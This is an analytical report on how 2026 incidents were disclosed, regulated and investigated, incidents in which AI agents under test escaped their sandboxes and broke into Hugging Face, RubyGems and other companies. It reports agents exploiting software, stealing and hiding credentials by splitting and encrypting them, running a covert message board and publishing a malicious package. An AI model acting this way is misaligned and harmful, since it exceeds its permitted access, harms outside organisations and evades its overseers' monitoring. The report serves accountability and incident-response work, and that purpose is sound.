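Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in their product. JFrog owed no such warning in July, before the requirement took effect. In a similar case today, it would be unclear whether an agent in a test that has gone wrong counts as a "malicious actor", and a manufacturer would be wise to assume that it does.

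### The missing RubyGems report

A second OpenAI incident has tested the European reporting duty more directly. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported in September that in May OpenAI's systems had infiltrated RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby. The registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May and had to delete over 500 malicious files. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its systems had used the platform only to get internet access for harmless tasks.

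A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal report about the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the report as required by the AI Act. That may be too strong, since Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

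OpenAI can fairly argue that four days without new accounts at a software registry is not serious harm to property, but registries supply software to many companies, and volunteers and staff had to clean up hundreds of files. The code's category for cyberattacks seems to fit, but the breach still has to be "serious". A regulator could remove much of this doubt by publishing examples. A cautious developer would file a short report whenever an agent has impaired an outside service, because doing so takes little effort and the developer need not concede that the law required it.

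The timing also matters for fines. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion happened three weeks earlier, so OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct in July. That argument would not apply to a failure to report an incident that the company recognised in August or later, even if the incident took place in May.

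### Subpoenas and inquiries in the United States

American officials have acted on the Hugging Face intrusion without waiting for a reporting law to apply. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the intrusion in August (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

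California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. By then the inquiry covered more than the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had disclosed others, including unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, and had sent notices to 100 third parties. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". Bonta's office wants more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

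Delaware's Department of Justice then issued an investigative subpoena, which Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The department had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, so it already had a connection to how the company is run.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is investigating several AI developers. It confirmed this at the end of September, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The article, citing Axios, also reports that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny also lists a lawsuit in which a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

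A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, but it is not a finding that the company broke the law. These inquiries still reduce the advantage of not looking for incidents, because an operator that owed no report under SB 53 may have to give the same state its transcripts, internal messages and alerts, and explain what staff did with them. The operator also has to keep these records once an attorney general has asked for them. Routine deletion of old transcripts can then create a new legal problem, so the security team should hear about the request on the day it arrives.

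OpenAI and other developers have also agreed with the White House on a framework for internal oversight and independent audits. Duball describes it as nonbinding, so it adds no enforceable deadline.

### The European Commission's questions

The Commission first asked the industry general questions. By 21 September it had sent developers its first formal requests for information, asking how they protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. On 9 October its scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

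Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed in a speech that day that the AI Office had sent requests, but did not name the companies. The link to the incidents calls for some caution because it came from Euronews, not from her speech.

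*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report in which a Commission spokesperson described further questions that had been put to both companies by late November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not have a complete count four months after the first disclosures, as one would expect when reporting depends on each company's judgement of severity.

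*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so the October reports of an investigation were only loosely accurate. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

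### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

Any such case can succeed only if Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not apply. This provision excludes from the Act any research, testing or development of AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Both companies' agents were being tested when they broke into other organisations.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, makes a related point to Soares. The Act is a product law built around the moment a product reaches the market, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the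 AI Office's powers apply before then.

An unnamed Commission official made the opposing case to Euronews, and Bot Mutiny quotes it at length. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

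The comparison is hard to support from the text of Article 2(8), which contains no clause that ends the exemption when a test goes wrong. It is appealing as policy, because the public gains little from freedom to test in private once the test is no longer private. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to be sealed, so they were trying to avoid testing of this kind.

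The Commission has a better argument, based on developers' duties. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. Other parts of the Act support this reading. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before they finish training it. The Act's introductory recitals also refer to the "development or use" of a model causing serious incidents. Both passages would be odd if the Act had nothing to do with unreleased models. Scannell's side can answer that recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and that a duty to notify does not bring every test within the Act.

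Release dates may matter more than either argument. The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection for testing a model that customers can already use. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI would struggle to describe that model's part in the test as activity before release. The internal research model, which did most of the work in the test, is the hardest case for the Commission because OpenAI never meant to release it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. This is plausible for a model that a company uses to run its business or build its products, but less so for one used only for experiments.

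The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg offered a narrower theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would let the Commission examine what a developer did to prevent an escape without treating the escape as a product launch. If the model was unreleased, the theory still depends on the lifecycle argument. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers already exist and that the AI Office mainly needs political backing, staff and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether the companies kept their commitments under the code of practice, including those on reassessing risks after serious incidents.

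The Commission will probably win a dispute over models that were already on the market, but may well lose one over a purely experimental model. A loss would leave a large gap, because the most capable and least restricted models are often still being tested. But the exemption in Article 2(8) applies only to the AI Act and requires research to comply with other EU law, so a developer cannot use it to avoid the GDPR or a national hacking offence. A developer unsure of its position can also report first and reserve the argument for later. If Hennis is right, OpenAI has already filed one report that it may not have been required to file.

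## Public disclosure

A public statement can reach those an operator cannot identify and notify privately, such as someone who unknowingly ran a malicious package or other developers whose tests may have the same fault. Most of the legal deadlines concern reports to authorities, so in 2026 the companies largely decided for themselves when to publish, how much to disclose and whether to publish jointly.

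### How the accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion changed

| Date | Published by | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; the model was unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's models had done it during a test |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | Dates, and a detailed reconstruction of the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The name of the exploited software, Artifactory; four accounts on other services; the "pre-release model" was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
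| 29 July | Hugging Face | The agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure |
| 5 August | OpenAI, in a conference talk | The agents' message board, and a history going back to May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Missed warning signs, and the date when OpenAI learned of its role |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, another research group | A different motive for the attack |

OpenAI published its first statement a day after connecting its models with the intrusion. The statement named OpenAI as responsible, which mattered most, but gave no dates for the attack or the discovery. It also included the misleading claim that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true only of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had detected the Hugging Face intrusion without help.

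The update of 28 July caused a similar misunderstanding. OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, but OpenAI had already released it, so the sentence was literally true. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) took it to mean that OpenAI had not intended any of the models for public release. OpenAI would have prevented the mistake by naming the released model and the research prototype in one sentence.

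OpenAI first described the message board on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Its incident page has no update for that date. The next update, on 26 August, links to the full report. Someone at an affected company who followed only the page would have learned about the board three weeks after the conference audience did.

In July OpenAI presented the incident mainly as evidence of how capable its models had become. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 37-page August report that also exposes inadequate monitoring and problems with the test. For example, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible. These details are more useful to other developers than the news that models are powerful, because developers can check their own tests for impossible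 tasks.

### One vendor and four developers

The incidents in Irregular's test environments reached the public in four instalments over seven weeks.

Anthropic went first, with a post on its website on 30 July. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, but nothing suggests that a reporter prompted the post.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August in its own post, titled "Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models". The title does not indicate that a model broke into anything. The post also covered the UK AI Security Institute's incident, which the institute had reported to OpenAI the day before. No published account shows that reporters forced the disclosure, but staying silent would have been difficult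 because Anthropic had already named Irregular and the institute was publishing its own report on 4 August.

Meta followed on 5 August with a statement to the press. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. The quoted statement does not name the model, but sources cited by The Information, a technology news site, identified it as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal environment. Meta was probably answering reporters, since sources were already talking, but the coverage does not establish who made contact first.

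In May, Gemini entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on Friday 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had revealed them, so its disclosure was clearly a response to reporting.

| Developer | Learned of it | Made public | Disclosure delay | How |
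|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Its own post |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days | Its own post |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | About 5 to 12 days | Press statement, probably in response to reporters |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | About 49 to 56 days | Confirmed a newspaper report |

The ranges for Meta and Google assume that Irregular told them between 24 and 31 July. Irregular has said only that it notified the "relevant labs" in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. The accusation is fair only if Google knew before Irregular's notice, and nothing published shows that it did. Seven weeks is better supported, and still about eight times as long as Anthropic or OpenAI took.

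Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the four announcements mainly describe a supplier's mistake rather than four laboratories independently losing control of their models. The shared fault explains why the models could reach the internet, but not what they did there, and Anthropic later concluded that its models had behaved recklessly. The headline also wrongly includes Anthropic, which found its incidents itself, among the companies that heard from Irregular.

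### What Irregular declined to say

On 7 August, after three developers had been named, a reporter asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins. It also didn't answer when asked whether it was looking for further incidents.

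If Irregular told Google in late July, as its September statement implies, it already knew on 7 August that there was a fourth developer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, which would explain why it refused to name a client. It is less clear why confidentiality would have stopped it from saying how many developers there were.

Irregular published its own findings on a Friday later in August. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post used terms such as "several" and "a handful" instead of exact counts. Irregular argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic had written in July that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected more generally that a shared cause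 does not make several break-ins into one incident.

Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. This reassurance applies only to its customers, which are AI developers, and not to the people affected by the intrusions.

Without a count from Irregular, outsiders can't work out how many organisations the models entered. Anthropic has described entries at four, Google at three, and OpenAI and Meta at one each. That makes nine if every victim was different. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described a fictional target whose name matched a real company or domain. If they used the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" on its victim's system, which would fit that explanation. A company attacked by several developers' models might receive a notice from each developer and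 reasonably assume that the later ones were duplicates.

It is also unclear what went wrong. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* says internet access was permitted so that the test could measure the model's hacking ability. Irregular has elsewhere called the access unintentional. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on how these "typically internet-enabled" tests would run. That could explain the conflicting accounts, since one side may have switched the internet on while the other believed it was off. The remedy depends on which version is true, because better technical checks would catch a faulty setting, but the parties also need a written agreement if they expected different things. Irregular and the four developers would have had to resolve the discrepancy if they had published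 a joint statement.

### Publishing early or waiting

The best evidence for early publication is what followed OpenAI's statement of 21 July. The statement contained few details, but knowing that a model had reached the internet from a sealed test was enough for Anthropic to start searching two days later. By the end of the month, Irregular was telling its other clients.

If OpenAI had waited for its full report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started its search about five weeks later than it did. Anthropic's models had caused four known incidents in the roughly 27 weeks from mid-January to late July. At that rate, another five weeks would have produced about 0.7 more incidents (4 × 5 ÷ 27). The estimate is crude because four incidents are too few to establish a steady rate, but it also leaves out the other three developers. This is the kind of risk to weigh against the benefits of a more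 polished report.

There are also good reasons to wait, since publicity can attract attackers to a victim that has not yet removed stolen credentials or an intruder's script. Anthropic took some risk by publishing while it was still trying to reach one of its three victims. It reduced that risk by withholding the companies' names, which a spokesperson also declined to give (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That was probably sufficient, because an attacker learns little from hearing that a model has broken into an unnamed company. If readers could recognise a victim from its description, the operator could also leave out its industry and the details of the affected system.

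An unfixed software flaw is another reason for caution. In its first statement, OpenAI withheld the name of the software its agents had exploited, and it identified Artifactory a week later. JFrog had confirmed a fix by 29 July, according to Forlini. Withholding the name let OpenAI warn other developers about the incident without immediately directing attackers to the product, but other companies running Artifactory had to wait a week to learn that they should check their servers. This reason for delay did not apply to the Gemini intrusions, because the model got in with guessed passwords and exposed credentials.

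Disclosing quickly also risks getting the facts wrong. The hurried statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly right about what had happened but wrong about why. The three incidents Anthropic reported were real, though it later found a fourth. A company can therefore promptly disclose what happened and say that it does not yet know why.

More time does not guarantee accuracy. Hugging Face published its confusing description of Modal in its detailed timeline, 11 days after its first statement. Anthropic got two facts wrong in its long September assessment. One was how long the malicious package stayed online, which it had described more accurately in July.

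Google waited longest and seems to have had the weakest reasons. Its security chief, Heather Adkins, said Google had made sure that the three companies knew, and Irregular said it had resolved all known issues weeks earlier. Google could have used the time to prepare a fuller account, but its statement contains much less than Anthropic published after six days. But Irregular's fault was already public by August, so an earlier statement from Google would probably have alerted few other developers. The delay mainly kept regulators and the public from knowing the full number of developers and victims involved.

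Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google does not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that it does not think flawed goals or judgement led the model to act against its developers' intentions. Google points out that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. One of Anthropic's research models did the same, but when Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been lucky. Google may be right about Gemini, but it would need to publish similar tests to show it.

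### Should a vendor warn all its clients and the public?

A vendor should warn every client that uses the same environment, without waiting to learn which of them had incidents. Each client can then pause its tests and search its transcripts. Only the vendor can send this warning, because clients don't usually know who the other clients are. Irregular did reasonably well, since OpenAI heard two days after Anthropic's formal notice, though Irregular might have been able to warn others sooner.

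It is harder to decide whether the vendor should also make a public announcement. Contracts may forbid it to reveal its clients' problems, and a developer can reasonably want to tell victims first and check the vendor's findings. But people who aren't clients of the vendor design similar exercises, and they could learn from what it found. One example is Irregular's observation that someone may register a fictional company's name as a real domain after a test is written. The vendor is also the only party that can give a total across its clients.

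A fixed delay would balance these interests. The vendor could give clients 14 days to publish, and then release the dates, the nature of the fault, and the number of clients and outside organisations involved, without naming them. If the 14 days had started on 29 July, Irregular would have published on 12 August. The public would have learned that a fourth developer was involved, 37 days before Google confirmed it.

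This would not have kept Google's secret for long. Sabin describes Google as one of the few AI laboratories that had not yet disclosed such a breach, so reporters would have guessed quickly. Clients should accept that risk when they sign the contract. If a vendor promises complete silence, everyone else in effect has to wait until its slowest client discloses the incident.

### What a useful report contains

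Readers of an incident report need to know when things happened, which models were involved, how widely the company searched, what the agents did to outsiders, which warnings people missed, and what remains uncertain. The table compares four disclosures from the summer. The OpenAI column covers only its incident with Irregular, and the Google column relies on press accounts of its statement.

| | AISI, 4 August | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI, 4 August | Google, 18 September |
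|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the activity | 25 to 28 July, with detection times | April for the earliest | None | May |
| Models | Both named | Two named, one unnamed research model | None named | Gemini, no version reported |
| Scope of search | 122 runs | 141,006 runs | Irregular's audit, still unfinished | None reported |
| Effects | 19 actions against outsiders | Described for each incident | One website exploited, credentials used | Three websites entered, "no damage" |
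| Missed signals or safeguards | Agents lacked clear rules for using the internet | No check for internet access, too little review of logs | None | None reported |
| Uncertainties | Agents' reasoning available only in summary | Promised updates, but overstated what the models believed | Audit continuing | None reported |

The scope of the search is easy to leave out of a disclosure, but it affects how readers should interpret the rest. A company that reports one incident after reading 50 transcripts has told the public much less than one that reports the same incident after reading 50,000. With Anthropic's figure, outsiders could also see in September what the first search had missed.

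Companies are likely to leave missed signals out of early statements because they are embarrassing. OpenAI did not publish the signals it had missed until 26 August. Missed signals are often the most useful part of a disclosure for other organisations, which may be ignoring the same kind of alert.

A useful standard for any public disclosure is whether an outside reader could falsify its claims. The Record reports Woodward's complaint about Irregular's findings that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". A claim that the company has improved its monitoring is too vague to meet this standard, but an auditor could check a claim that, since 1 September, a named system has ended any test that contacts an unlisted address.

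In the invented case of Larch and Quay, the companies publish jointly on 6 April. Their statement could be short:

> On 2 March an AI agent that Larch was testing logged in to Quay's systems without permission, using an access token from a public web page. It downloaded a file containing about 200 customers' names and delivery addresses. On 12 March Quay found an account the agent had created. Larch identified its agent as the cause on 20 March and told Quay on 23 March. Quay has revoked the token and contacted the customers in the file. Larch's monitoring had flagged the run on 3 March, but nobody reviewed the flag. Larch has searched all 4,100 of its test runs since January and found no other case, but it has not yet searched older runs. We don't know why the agent left its assigned task, and will report what we find by 6 May.

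The statement gives readers enough information to calculate each delay, including the embarrassing ones. Because Quay signs it too, Larch can't easily play down the effects. But either side can hold up a joint statement, and a victim that wants the operator's help may agree to gentler wording than it would choose alone. OpenAI's statement of 21 July included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive and announced that Hugging Face would get special access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence. The detailed timeline that Hugging Face published itself was therefore valuable, even though OpenAI contributed to it. If two companies can't agree on a text within a week or so, they should publish separately and each note where they disagree.

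### Anthropic's redacted transcript

On 30 July Anthropic promised to release, within a week, a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It announced the release in its 9 September assessment, so it appears to have missed its deadline by about five weeks.

The transcript is still the most informative evidence that any of the four developers has published. It lets outsiders test Anthropic's interpretation, which had already changed once. At one point, the model wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about a website's defences, then talked itself out of that conclusion in its next step. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly stated this in only about 1% of cases during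 the run. Outside researchers can use the transcript to repeat that experiment with a different model or different questions.

The published run is from the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four, so Anthropic did not choose a flattering example, but it is only one run out of seven. The four Opus 4.7 runs, which Anthropic had ranked as having the most serious impact, remain private to protect the company they attacked. That is a good reason, but it means the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary of the worst damage.

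Redaction also gave only limited protection. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that someone called Boyd identified the package as "mlflow-ui". Boyd posted about it on 6 September, three days before Anthropic announced the transcript, and had apparently written up the finding about a month earlier. The package had been on a public registry, so it had probably left publicly searchable traces. A company deciding what to redact should check whether an outsider could recover the details from public records.

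In this case Anthropic could have published the package's name from the start. The name doesn't identify the security vendor whose database the model entered, and it would have let other companies check whether they had installed the package or kept a copy.

### What OpenAI left out

Forlini notes that OpenAI's August report does not include the prompt that its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. There is some evidence that the company should regard the prompt as a security measure, though it may not. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident and, just before a harmful step, inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time with a reminder and never without one. OpenAI's agents might have reacted differently, but other developers can't judge how far the prompt contributed without seeing it. ExploitGym comes with standard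 prompt templates, so OpenAI could at least have said whether it had changed them.

The report also lacks code and examples of the agents' real messages. Leaving out the code is defensible, since Hugging Face had already published some and more might help attackers. It is harder to justify leaving out the messages, because OpenAI staff had shown some at Black Hat three weeks earlier.

For someone judging how OpenAI handled the incident, the missing details about the May warning and the notices to other account holders matter more than either of these. Publishing those details would reveal nothing about how to attack a system.

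### Correcting the record

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents in two steps. On 31 August it described them as a failure of operational security together with two problems in the models' behaviour. On 9 September it restated its July position and said it no longer held it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls the willingness to publish a contradictory result the most solid thing about the document. The praise is deserved, since the company could have adopted the new explanation without acknowledging the change.

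A day later Anthropic added a note correcting the two factual errors in the assessment. PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had entered one neighbouring system, not several. The note gives both the old and new versions, so readers can see what changed. Corrections rarely reach everyone who copied the original, and noze's article, for example, still gives 90 minutes.

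OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July statement, where they are easy to find, but left the original text unchanged. After the update of 26 August, the page still attributed the attack to a search for the test's solutions, with no note beside that passage that METR had reached a different conclusion. Anyone who skips the updates will come away with the old explanation. Hugging Face corrected its passage about Modal directly, but Forlini describes the change as quiet, and people who had already read that OpenAI's agents had hacked a second company had no reason to look again.

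A company should correct an error in the passage where it appears and add a dated note giving the original wording. If the error harmed someone else's reputation, as it did Modal's, the company should also contact the news outlets that repeated it.

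## Joint and independent investigation

Most of the corrections to the first public accounts came from slower investigations, in which people compared records that no single organisation held. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Preserve the logs, the machines and the exact model versions.
2. Agree who does what, and who may see what.
3. Put both organisations' records on one clock.
4. Match the actions in the transcripts with entries in the server logs.
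5. Test competing explanations against the combined record.
6. Write down what nobody could establish.

The operator and the affected organisation can do all of this together. In an independent investigation, outsiders do some of it or check the results, and what they can find depends heavily on what the companies let them see.

### Stopping the activity without destroying the evidence

Stopping an agent can erase part of the record. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, which wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. OpenAI says it preserved the storage when it took the system offline, so a copy of the board probably survived, but it will only help if someone reads it.

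The response on 20 July carried similar risks. OpenAI's staff shut down six containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also wiped compromised machines and reinstalled the software. These steps were necessary, but each can remove traces of what the intruder did. If there is time, responders should disconnect a machine from the network, then copy its memory and disk before wiping it. They should copy the memory first because its contents are lost when the machine loses power.

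Some evidence disappears without anyone deciding to delete it. METR found that most of the transcripts it received lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the containers had reset during the run. An operator can avoid this by sending each line of the transcript to separate storage as the agent produces it. Regular copies of the package store would also have helped. METR's copy of the main message board dates from 20 July, by which time agents had enough access to edit it. METR thinks they probably did not edit it, but could not rule it out.

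Preserving evidence should not delay the removal of working access. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes finding a cloud credential in files that the agents had left on public pages. The credential was valid for only about six hours, so waiting for a careful forensic copy would have left it usable until it expired. Revoking a credential normally leaves the logs intact, so responders rarely have to choose between preserving evidence and removing access.

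The operator also needs to keep the model and its prompt, settings and tools. Anthropic discovered its July explanation was wrong partly by rerunning its models from points in the original transcripts with the evidence changed. METR could not do this with the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had encrypted it and moved it to restricted storage. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to stop further harm, but it prevented the most useful experiments. OpenAI could have allowed investigators to run the model on a sealed machine with no network connection.

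### Roles, lawyers and confidentiality

One person should keep the master timeline, and each organisation should name someone who can release records. The agreement should say who may see personal data and stolen credentials, and should leave the affected organisation free to inform its customers and regulators. Each organisation should keep an untouched original of everything it shares, with a hash that would reveal any later change.

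Outside specialists may work for the company's lawyers. OpenAI's report describes CrowdStrike, a security company, as an external adviser that helped to validate key findings and suggest improvements, but also lists it among the experts "retained to assist counsel". This arrangement is common after a breach in the United States, because the law may then protect the specialists' work from disclosure to people who sue the company. The protection isn't certain. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that Mandiant had written about its data breach.

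CrowdStrike's involvement makes OpenAI's technical account more credible, but it doesn't replace a public independent review. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "key findings" which conclusions CrowdStrike checked. A company could solve this by publishing a short signed statement from its outside specialists that lists what they examined and where they disagreed.

Investigators also hold sensitive records. In August 2026, METR reported two security incidents of its own, in which attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company is entitled to ask how an investigator will store transcripts that contain other people's passwords.

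### Putting the records on one clock

Investigators cannot match two records until they know how the times in them relate. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions and said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. METR estimated the action times itself and checked its method against those 20.

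The published timelines still differ on one early event. noze, summarising Hugging Face's report, says the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal customer's machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the agents' first command there to 08:30. The gap of about four and a half hours is too long for ordinary clock error, and most time-zone mistakes would give a whole number of hours. The companies may be counting different events. The gap affects how much warning the customer could have had.

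In the invented case, Larch's transcript and Quay's server log might line up like this:

| Larch's transcript | Quay's server log | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05, logs in | 09:14:12, login with the leaked token | The same event, with Quay's clock 7 seconds ahead |
| 09:31:20, creates "route-sync2" | 09:31:27, new account "route-sync2" | The same event, which confirms the 7 seconds |
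| 10:22:10, requests a customer file; reply incomplete | 10:22:17, whole file sent | All 200 customers' details left Quay |
| 10:40:00, reports deleting a booking | No entry | The deletion probably failed, if Quay logs deletions |
| No entry | 11:05:12, login with the same token from another address | Another intruder, or a gap in the transcript |

A steady difference suggests that a clock is fast or slow. If the difference grows through the day, the clock is drifting, and if it varies erratically, some of the matches are probably wrong. The account name is distinctive enough for investigators to match records without relying on the times, so they can use those matches to work out the offset.

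The last three rows show why the companies need both records. Without Quay's record, Larch could not have known whether the file arrived, and might have admitted to a deletion that never happened. Quay might have blamed Larch's agent for the login at 11:05 if it had only its own record.

An agent's own records may be unreliable, so investigators also need logs that the agent could not alter. The most useful are records of outgoing network traffic, logins, permission changes, commands sent to the cloud provider, and files read from storage, all kept on a system the agent's accounts cannot reach. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record and monitor AI behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

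### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face based most of its reconstruction on the agents' own logs, which its team had retrieved from the Modal customer's container while removing the intruder. The logs covered about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

Schneier quotes Hugging Face's description of the method. The team recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. It linked the actions to the commands the agents had run and to answers they had submitted for the benchmark. Then it compared them with Hugging Face's own logs, particularly those from the machines that process datasets.

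This was partly luck, because Hugging Face might have lost its best source if Modal or its customer had deleted the container at the first sign of abuse. A responder who traces an attack to a rented machine should immediately ask the host to isolate it and keep a copy. The host or the machine's owner should do the copying, since an investigator who enters without permission may be breaking the law too.

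The agents had read an internal database, and Hugging Face needed to know whether they had copied all of it. Network flow logs record how much data moved between two addresses but not what the data was. If a database holds 200 gigabytes and only one gigabyte left the machine, nobody copied the whole database, even with a good deal of compression. noze reports that flow logs ruled out bulk extraction. Hugging Face also compared the hashes of its published packages with the expected values, and the hashes matched. Neither check depended on the agents' account of what they had done.

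HiddenLayer collected further evidence without help from either company. Its monitoring had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. The upload times cover less than nine hours, from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, but the agents gained most of their access during that period.

The files support Hugging Face's account of that evening, but an outside investigator can miss a lot. HiddenLayer could not read many of the encrypted files and did not see how the agents first got in. It also warned that examining files this way cannot prove where they came from. It is confident of their origin because it collected them directly from the agents' repositories.

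### Why a plain search missed most of the secrets

Hugging Face's first search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Programs that look for leaked credentials usually search for known patterns, such as the "hf_" at the start of Hugging Face's tokens. The agents had cut much of their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key, so the patterns were no longer there.

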